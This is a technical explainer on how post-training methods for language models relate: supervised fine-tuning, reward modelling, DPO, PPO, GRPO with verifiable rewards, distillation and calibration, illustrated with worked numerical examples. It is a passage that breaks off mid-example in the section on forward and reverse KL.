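# How fine-tuning and alignment methods relate in training language models

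## What fine-tuning, alignment and post-training mean

Post-training turns a language model from a general predictor of text into a system people can use. It follows pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on a very large collection of text until it predicts that text well. The main post-training techniques are supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and distillation. Developers tend to apply these in sequence, and diagrams tend to show them as separate stages. Researchers disagree about whether the stages are really distinct, partly because the terms name quite different kinds of things.

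A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and then a full stop a probability of 0.5, the response "Canberra." has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

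The network's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights so that the network gives high probability to text people have written, and the result is a base model. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. On the web, one quiz question often follows another, so the model may well continue the prompt with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", which is a good prediction but doesn't answer the question.

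Further training adjusts the model's weights so that some continuations become more probable. If the training example is "Canberra.", the algorithm raises the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 slightly, and those of the competing continuations fall by the same amount. The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so a change made for one question also affects questions outside the training data. A limited set of examples can therefore teach a general habit of answering, but a stage of training can also disturb behaviour that its designers never considered.

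### An operation, an aim and a period

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by training an already trained model further. How much of the model changes can vary. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can mean updating every parameter, freezing some layers, or training only a small add-on module. The purpose can vary too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images, which would not usually be called alignment. A person who fine-tunes a downloadable model to remove its refusals performs the same operation, with an aim nearly the opposite of alignment.

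Alignment is, roughly, the aim of making a model act as people intend and within the limits they set. Fine-tuning is one way to pursue it. Developers can also build safety in during pretraining, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) concerns safety of this kind and ways to transfer it to other models by distillation. They can also filter what goes into and comes out of the model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 combines two of these approaches, since its censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters at deployment, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The same work argues that alignment is not a thin, detachable layer over a neutral core, because fine-tuning alters the parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. That seems right, but it does not settle how deep the change is, because a network can store a shallow habit in the same weights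 as its knowledge.

"Alignment" has a second sense, which causes confusion. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses "behavioral alignment" to mean how closely a model's outputs match human responses, and by that measure post-training makes models less aligned. This may be what a developer wants if the model no longer reproduces human error or noise.

Post-training covers whatever the developer does to the weights between the end of pretraining and the model's release. Its boundaries are not sharp, because many developers now insert a stage called mid-training, which uses pretraining methods on more selective data, and developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Afdideh and his co-authors use the term much more broadly, for 48 techniques that change an existing model's behaviour, including some, such as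 prompting and document retrieval, that leave the weights unchanged. Their scheme is still helpful because it records what a technique changes and why it is used on separate axes, so the same technique can be classified as both fine-tuning and alignment.

The loose use of the term "fine-tuning" has legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may take on a provider's obligations, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the Act has no technical definition of fine-tuning. Guidelines from the European Commission instead use a threshold of one third of the original training compute, which would miss edits that change a model drastically with little compute.

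### Where the term came from

"Post-training" in its present sense began at OpenAI, according to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk that draws on his work on open models such as Tülu and Olmo. He dates the term's first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits "the post-training alignment process" with better factuality and behaviour. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already used the word in *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, but for extra training between pretraining and fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's usage includes fine-tuning. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had learned from formal text such as Wikipedia, where the missing word in "The ___ is bright" is probably "sun". After further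 training on laptop reviews, it might predict "screen" instead.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report uses both "RLHF post-training" and "RLHF fine-tuning" for what appears to be the same work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. The report's credits list "Deployment & post-training" as a group within the vision team, while "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment" is a separate division. The term "post-training" soon became more prominent. By the time of Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training*, a seminar with two of ChatGPT's developers, one of the speakers was Vice President of Research (Post-Training), and the announcement listed fine-tuning and alignment as problems within the field.

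Definitions of post-training have also changed. A public explainer from OpenAI describes it as aligning the model to human values and making it useful, effective and safe, so alignment is part of the definition. Lambert's 2026 definition includes only making base models more useful for downstream tasks. By then, the work had changed too. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI used their combined computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share going to pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share going to post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The term "fine-tuning" describes this work poorly because it suggests small adjustments at the end.

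### What goes into the period

The terms used in post-training refer to different kinds of things. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is an objective that raises the probability of given example responses. Preference optimisation is another objective, which makes the model favour the response a judge preferred over the one the judge rejected. Distillation is defined by the source of the training signal, a teacher model whose outputs or probabilities a student model learns to reproduce. Calibration is a property, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and any stage of training may improve or damage it.

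Reinforcement learning is one of the objectives, and it raises the expected reward on responses the model itself produces. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, as in RLHF, or from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes a software test. Training with automatic checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

These are different types of thing, so they overlap. DeepSeek had R1 write out its reasoning on many problems and then fine-tuned smaller models on the results. That training is supervised fine-tuning by its objective and distillation by the source of its data, so the two terms describe one step rather than a sequence. Calibration overlaps with all the others. Afdideh and colleagues list it among their techniques, and engineers can indeed calibrate a finished model by fitting a small correction on top, but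 training for other purposes can also change calibration. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 gave well-calibrated answers on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". This seems to be a side effect of training for other things.

### Policies, rollouts and distance

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these methods comes from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, so a language model is a policy if each next token is treated as an action. A rollout is a response sampled from the model during training. Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own current rollouts, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as a human writer, a teacher model or an older checkpoint (a saved copy) of the same model.

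Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the distinction between off-policy and on-policy training as the most basic in the field, ahead of the form of the objective, because it determines which mistakes the model can learn from. In off-policy training, the model practises continuing good text that someone else began. In use, it has to continue its own text, errors included, and only on-policy training has it do the same. They also separate these terms from "offline" and "online", which describe whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing. On their account, distillation can be off-policy, with the student copying a teacher's finished texts, or on-policy, with the teacher grading the student's own rollouts.

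Much post-training also tries to keep the model from straying too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen earlier checkpoint, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the reference model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers half the time and produces another quiz question the other half. After some training the policy answers nine times in ten. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

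0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence between two identical models is zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models here gives 0.511. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general objective for most post-training, in which the trainer multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the shift above is 0.037. If an answer earns 1 and a quiz question earns 0, the shift raises the average reward by much more than that, from 0.5 to 0.9.

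When the reference model is the checkpoint from the previous stage, the two stages are linked by design, because the later stage's objective includes that checkpoint.

### Three senses of "distinct"

People who call the stages distinct may mean that they have **different objectives**. SFT trains a model to copy examples, while reinforcement learning trains it to earn reward, so the objectives seem different. Jiang and colleagues think the difference is shallow. They rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with a special reward and conclude that training with both "ultimately collapses to the RL objective". Unlike an ordinary reward, this one depends on the model's current probabilities, so how much the rewriting proves is open to dispute. If the objectives really differ, the best possible policy under one should differ from the best under the other, even with unlimited data and computing power.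 If they are the same objective written in two ways, a single run with a combined loss should be able to replace the sequence. Mathematics can settle whether the objectives differ, within its assumptions, but not what happens when two runs use the same formula with different data.

Or they may mean **separable effects**, where each stage changes behaviour in its own way without undoing the changes made by the others. If so, omitting a stage should remove only that stage's contribution, swapping two stages should produce much the same model, and the gains from an early stage should survive a later one. If the effects are not separable, order will matter, later training will weaken the effects of earlier training, and some changes will come from a combination of stages.

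GPT-4 shows how hard it is to tell from the outside which training stage caused an effect. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so OpenAI attributed exam ability mainly to pretraining. The same post-training also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and damaged calibration, but comparing the model before and after all of post-training cannot show which stage caused either change. Another effect, the loss of human likeness, may have no single origin. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports average effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These effects are small, and the three groups may have some training in common, since makers of reasoning models often include some instruction tuning too.

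If swapping two training stages changes the outcome, that is evidence against their effects being separable. But we can infer almost nothing about their objectives from this, because training with the same objective on two datasets in turn can also give a result that depends on which dataset came last.

The remaining sense is **different jobs**, of which Zhao and colleagues name three. Support expansion lets the model produce behaviour that it almost never produced before, policy reshaping shifts probability among behaviours it already produces, and consolidation carries a gain over into a later or cheaper model. If a model finds a certain step in a proof once in ten thousand attempts before training and once in five afterwards, that is support expansion. Going from one in five to three in five is reshaping. The line between the two depends on a threshold that the analyst picks, so the distinction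 is less sharp than the formulas suggest.

If post-training consists of distinct jobs, neglecting one should produce a recognisable failure that more of the others does not repair. Some jobs should also have to come before others, since a model cannot be rewarded for a step it never takes. If post-training is instead one undifferentiated phase, enough of any one method should suffice. The jobs are not tied to particular methods, though. Zhao and colleagues allow that SFT may expand support in one setting and reshape in another, and that reinforcement learning, mostly a reshaper, can expand support when it explores widely enough. A developer could therefore use a different method for the same job, and two stages with the same objective, such as SFT on conversations followed by SFT on mathematics, could do different jobs.

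## How supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning work

Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning all update a model's weights in the same way. The training algorithm computes a number, called a loss if lower is better, and the gradient, which describes how a tiny change in each weight would affect that number. It then uses the gradient to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the number. The methods differ in what the number measures and where the training text comes from.

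### Supervised fine-tuning

To get the SFT loss for one example, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the example response, adds these up and flips the sign:

loss = −[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response and π is the model, seen as a policy. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example response is "It is Canberra". The model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, because it favours Sydney for the last one. The loss is

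−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.22

More than 70% of this loss comes from the one token the model got wrong. The weight updates follow a similar pattern. The network gives every possible token a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three tokens in the example.

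SFT is usually off-policy, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, and one error can lead to more. Jiang and colleagues liken it to behaviour cloning, an older technique with the same problem, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions.

With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest loss produces each kind of response as often as it appears in the examples. If 70% of the example responses open with a greeting, that policy greets the user 70% of the time. The loss doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones, so the quality of the result depends on whoever chose the data.

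Pretraining applies the same loss to every token of a text. In SFT, developers usually count only the response tokens, because the user will supply the prompt and the model doesn't need to learn to write it. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. If every token counted, about 95% of the terms in the loss would come from the prompt, and the model would mostly practise reproducing users' requests. The model still processes the prompt as context, so leaving it out of the loss doesn't save that computation.

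In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a three-step method adapted from earlier work on summarisation. The first step was SFT. They trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labellers. The loss on held-out examples began to get worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings of the model. Matching the exact wording of a demonstration is evidently only a rough measure of what people want from a response.

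### From comparisons to a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. To train on such judgements, developers need a model of how they arise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and its usual model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B is

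p(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The unit of reward is therefore tied to how consistently people choose. Pairs of InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, each of them would have picked the favoured response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6.

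A reward model estimates these scores. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. The loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 lower. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled these into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in many pairs. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

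The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences or two groups of people who want opposite things. With two such groups, the fitted reward describes an average that may suit neither. The model also determines only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, and their method relies on this.

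### Maximising reward without straying

Once there is a reward, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses earn as much of it as possible. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text people compared, however, and a policy that maximises the reward alone may end up with odd responses that the model overrates, or with one high-scoring response given every time. RLHF therefore subtracts the KL penalty described earlier, usually with the SFT model as the reference:

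average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability for it times exp(reward / β). Dividing each of these products by Z(x), their sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Written out, the objective is the average of r − β ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of ln(π / π_ref) − r/β, which is the average of ln[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))]. The denominator is the unnormalised form of π_best. Normalising it changes the expression to

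KL(π ‖ π_best) − ln Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has its minimum value of zero when the two distributions are identical. Therefore π = π_best minimises the objective.

In the earlier example, where the reference model answers the question about Australia half the time and only an answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy with β = 1 answers 73% of the time. With β = 0.455, it answers 90% of the time. With a typical β of 0.1, the multiplier for an answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy answers more than 99.99% of the time. A β this small does little to keep the policy close to the reference model when rewards differ by a whole point.

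Because the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response that model can't produce stays impossible. If the reference model produces a response once in a million times, and only that response earns the reward, its probability rises to about 2% under the theoretically optimal policy with β = 0.1. But an algorithm that learns by sampling would first have to find the response, and its chance of doing so in 64 attempts is about one in 16,000.

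Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error, while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues start by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

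r(x, y) = β ln[π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

So if someone handed over the best policy, its probabilities would reveal the reward it was best for, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) appears in both and cancels:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln[π_best(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π_best(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

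This expresses human preferences using only the policy and the reference model. The last step is to put the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π_best and to fit it to the recorded preferences, just as one would fit a reward model:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β ln[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

Each logarithm in this formula, called a log-ratio, measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen response is about seven times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is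 −ln 0.622 = 0.474. Even these large changes in probability imply only a 62% preference for the chosen response under the formula, so training continues to widen the gap between the log-ratios.

The gradient gives the direction of this push. Moving the weights to reduce the loss means moving them along

β × σ(−0.5) × [gradient of ln π(chosen) − gradient of ln π(rejected)]

where 0.5 is the difference for this pair. The first term in the brackets is exactly the step SFT would take if the chosen response were a demonstration. The second is the same step in reverse, lowering the rejected response. The factor in front is a weight, here 0.1 × 0.378 = 0.038. It shrinks as the model separates the pair and grows when the model has the order wrong.

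The weight is essential. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones without it, the model's summaries of forum posts collapsed into the word "when", repeated line after line. A probability can keep falling towards zero, so an algorithm that keeps lowering it can always reduce its loss further while making the model worse at everything else. With the weight, each pair gradually stops affecting training.

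DPO also differs from SFT in which tokens it trains. If the chosen response is "It is Canberra" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney", the updates for "It is" cancel exactly, because the same tokens follow the same text in both. The remaining update raises the probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney". SFT on the chosen response would train all three tokens.

The chosen response can still become less probable during training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3. With −1 and −6, both responses have become less probable, and the lost probability has moved to other responses that nobody judged. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for both responses, so lowering the probability of one may also lower that of the other.

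In their original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. DPO is also simpler because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But the model learns what people want only from a fixed set of response pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one SFT model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on five open preference datasets with identical settings. A general-purpose dataset raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 12.1 to 22.7. A dataset made only of code raised the score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered the score on school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. Because the objective and starting point were the same each time, knowing that a training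 stage used DPO is little help in working out what it did to a model.

They also checked the pairs with an independent reward model, which scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. The reward model may be wrong about some of the others, but the study also found that misordered pairs made the trained models worse. The formula for the weight suggests a reason, since a mislabelled pair gets more weight than a correctly labelled one when the model already favours the better response. Pairs that differ too little are also a problem. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets often express nearly the same values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's values.

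### Proximal policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it writes itself. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a response, computes the step SFT would take to make that response more probable, and multiplies the step by the reward. If all responses earn between 5 and 6, this makes every sampled response more probable, even though only the small differences in reward show which responses are better. Most algorithms therefore subtract an estimate of the expected reward from each response's reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for a response that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.

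Sampling responses is expensive, and an engineer would like to take several steps with each batch. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated steps can go much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to prevent this. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

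min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range and ε is usually about 0.2. Suppose the model sampled a token with probability 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases at 0.24. The minimum ensures that the limit applies only to progress. If a token with a positive advantage has slipped to 0.20 because of changes made for other tokens, the objective still pulls it back up.

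The evidence for clipping came from simulated robotics and video games. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With no limit on the steps, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

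Ouyang and colleagues used PPO for the third step of InstructGPT. The policy started as a copy of the SFT model and responded to prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored each complete response, and a KL penalty applied at every token where the policy diverged from the reference model. A value model estimated the expected reward partway through a response, so that the algorithm could compute an advantage for each token. Training therefore used four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

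After this training, the model did worse on some public language benchmarks. To counter this, the team mixed ordinary pretraining steps into the PPO steps, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way. Their reinforcement learning stage therefore had three objectives: increasing reward, staying close to the SFT model and predicting web text.

### Group relative policy optimisation and verifiable rewards

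The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it has a hard task, because the reward arrives only at the end of a response. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. In their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question many times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expected reward. The advantage of answer i is

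Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Two answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so

- each of the two correct answers gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each of the six wrong answers gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

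Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A correct solution that contains a false start gets +1.73 on the false start too. The method relies on many samples to average this out, since false starts should be more common in wrong answers. The full objective uses PPO's clipping, averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the group of G answers, and subtracts the KL penalty:

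(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β KLᵢₜ }

Here |oᵢ| is the length of answer i, and t runs over its tokens. The algorithm estimates the penalty at each token as k − ln k − 1, where k is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, then k is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.193. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

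If the model later solves the same problem seven times out of eight, each correct answer gets an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. Training shifts from reinforcing rare correct answers to suppressing rare wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

RLVR is usually paired with GRPO, but GRPO is a method for turning rewards into weight changes, while RLVR refers to where the rewards come from. Shao and colleagues themselves trained a reward model to score the answers, although its training labels came from checking answers by rule. A direct check takes less computation and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it works only for tasks where a program can test for success.

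Later versions of GRPO have dropped parts of the original formula. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) uses a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the influence of very hard and very easy questions. With the division, a question the model gets right once in eight attempts has 66% as much total influence as one it gets right half the time. Without it, the figure is 44%. This version also divides by a fixed constant instead of each answer's length. Under the original formula, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, which favours long wrong answers over short ones.

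They also leave out the KL penalty, following other recent work. Without it, the exact solution from earlier no longer applies, and all policies that always give correct answers are equally good, however far they have moved from the SFT model. The previous stage influences the result only by providing the starting weights.

### What reinforcement learning changed in DeepSeekMath

Shao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on 776,000 mathematics examples. They then ran GRPO on about 144,000 of the same questions, with 64 answers per question and β = 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test, although the GRPO questions were all in English. The model had already seen these questions during SFT, so the gain must have come from generating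 answers and having them graded.

They then sampled many answers to each test question. After GRPO, the most common answer was correct more often, but the chance that at least one answer was correct did not rise. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Zhao and colleagues call this policy reshaping, and it fits the exact solution, in which reward multiplies existing probabilities. This is one result from a small model, and the team suspected that reusing the SFT questions had limited what the model could discover.

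A related experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model helps to show which parts of the training matter. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the SFT model answers each question several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss. The experiment compared this with an online version, in which the current model generates the answers instead of the original SFT model. The two did about equally well at first, but the online version did clearly better later, when the current model had become more different from the original. GRPO did better still, and unlike the other two methods, it also makes wrong answers less likely. So on these two benchmarks, fresh samples and negative examples each seem to have helped. The online version is hard to classify because it uses the SFT loss but learns on-policy from a reward, like reinforcement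 learning.

### What each method needs from its starting model

Of the three methods, SFT depends least on what the starting model can already do. The gradient for a target token grows as the token's probability falls, so SFT works even when the model would almost never write the response by itself. It does require a person or another model that can write good responses.

DPO needs a reference model that resembles the model that wrote the response pairs. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues recommend, the SFT model writes both responses in each pair and then serves as the reference. Developers who use a public dataset often don't have the model that wrote it, so Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the chosen responses first, to bring the reference model closer to the missing one. Bhatia and colleagues give training stability as another common reason for doing SFT before preference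 optimisation. SimPO, a variant which they also test, uses no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses.

PPO with a learned reward needs a policy whose responses the reward model can score reliably. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between responses from SFT models. If a base model continued a question with more questions, its text would be unlike anything in those comparisons, and the reward model's scores would be unreliable.

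GRPO with verifiable rewards needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, only about 0.6% of groups of 64 answers will contain a correct one, and the rest contribute nothing to training. If it solves the problem one time in five, practically every group is useful. Some algorithms keep sampling until a correct answer turns up, which Yan and colleagues report can triple the computation on average. Others, including theirs, mix in demonstrations. SFT often gets a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, but a base model that already solves a fair share of the problems can start on GRPO directly.

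## How distillation and calibration work

Developers mostly use distillation to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one, though a model can also act as its own teacher. Distillation affects calibration because a student can copy its teacher's confidence without being right as often.

### Learning from text or from probabilities

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on text generated by the teacher, which is how DeepSeek passed R1's reasoning on to smaller models. This method requires only the teacher's responses, but at each position the text shows only the token the teacher generated, not how probable the alternatives were.

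*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a teacher network that classifies pictures. It may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to the photo being a carrot. A student that matches these probabilities learns which things resemble each other as well as which label is right.

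In a language model, the loss for matching probabilities at one position is

loss = −Σ q(a) ln π(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, π(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the next word should name Australia's capital. The teacher gives Canberra 0.8, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The gradient changes each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so by +0.5, −0.45 and −0.05. With SFT on a text in which the teacher wrote "Canberra", the changes would be +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1. Over many sampled texts the SFT changes average out to the same values, so the two methods have the same target, but the probabilities give a less noisy signal. They also require access to the teacher's internals and, in the basic version, a shared vocabulary.

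If a teacher is nearly certain, the small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the scores z by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing a network's scores by a temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1. Scores of 6, 2 and 0 give 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% when T is 1, but 63%, 23% and 14% when T is 4. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a larger network's softened probabilities. The larger network made 67. In another test, the small network's training data contained no 3s. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test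 set. What it knew about 3s must have come from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

### Context distillation

The teacher can be the same model with a better prompt. Developers often put instructions in front of every conversation, but these take up space in the model's limited input and cost computation each time. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method with a prompt designed to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Its loss is

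KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ π(X))

where C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, p₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. This is alignment by its aim, fine-tuning by its operation and distillation by the source of its signal. Contractors who talked to the models seemed to notice a small loss of quality compared with using the prompt itself.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write responses without the prompt and the teacher score them with the prompt. On medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% without a prompt and 66.4% with one. Ordinary context distillation raised the unprompted score to 71.0%, and the on-policy version to 76.3%. Both students beat the prompted model they were imitating, perhaps because training also gave them practice on questions from the same dataset. On a safety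 classification task, the two methods did about equally well with this model.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so it can measure how far a student is from its teacher in two ways. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), averages over what the teacher would write, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), averages over what the student would write. SFT on a teacher's text minimises forward KL, since its expected loss differs from forward KL only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, with the reference model in the teacher's place.

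A student that could match the teacher exactly would bring both measures to zero, but the measures give different results when it can't. Suppose a teacher gives a journey's length as "100 kilometres" half the time and "62 miles" the other half, with rare mistakes. Suppose the student is too weak to link the number to the unit, so it has to choose each independently.

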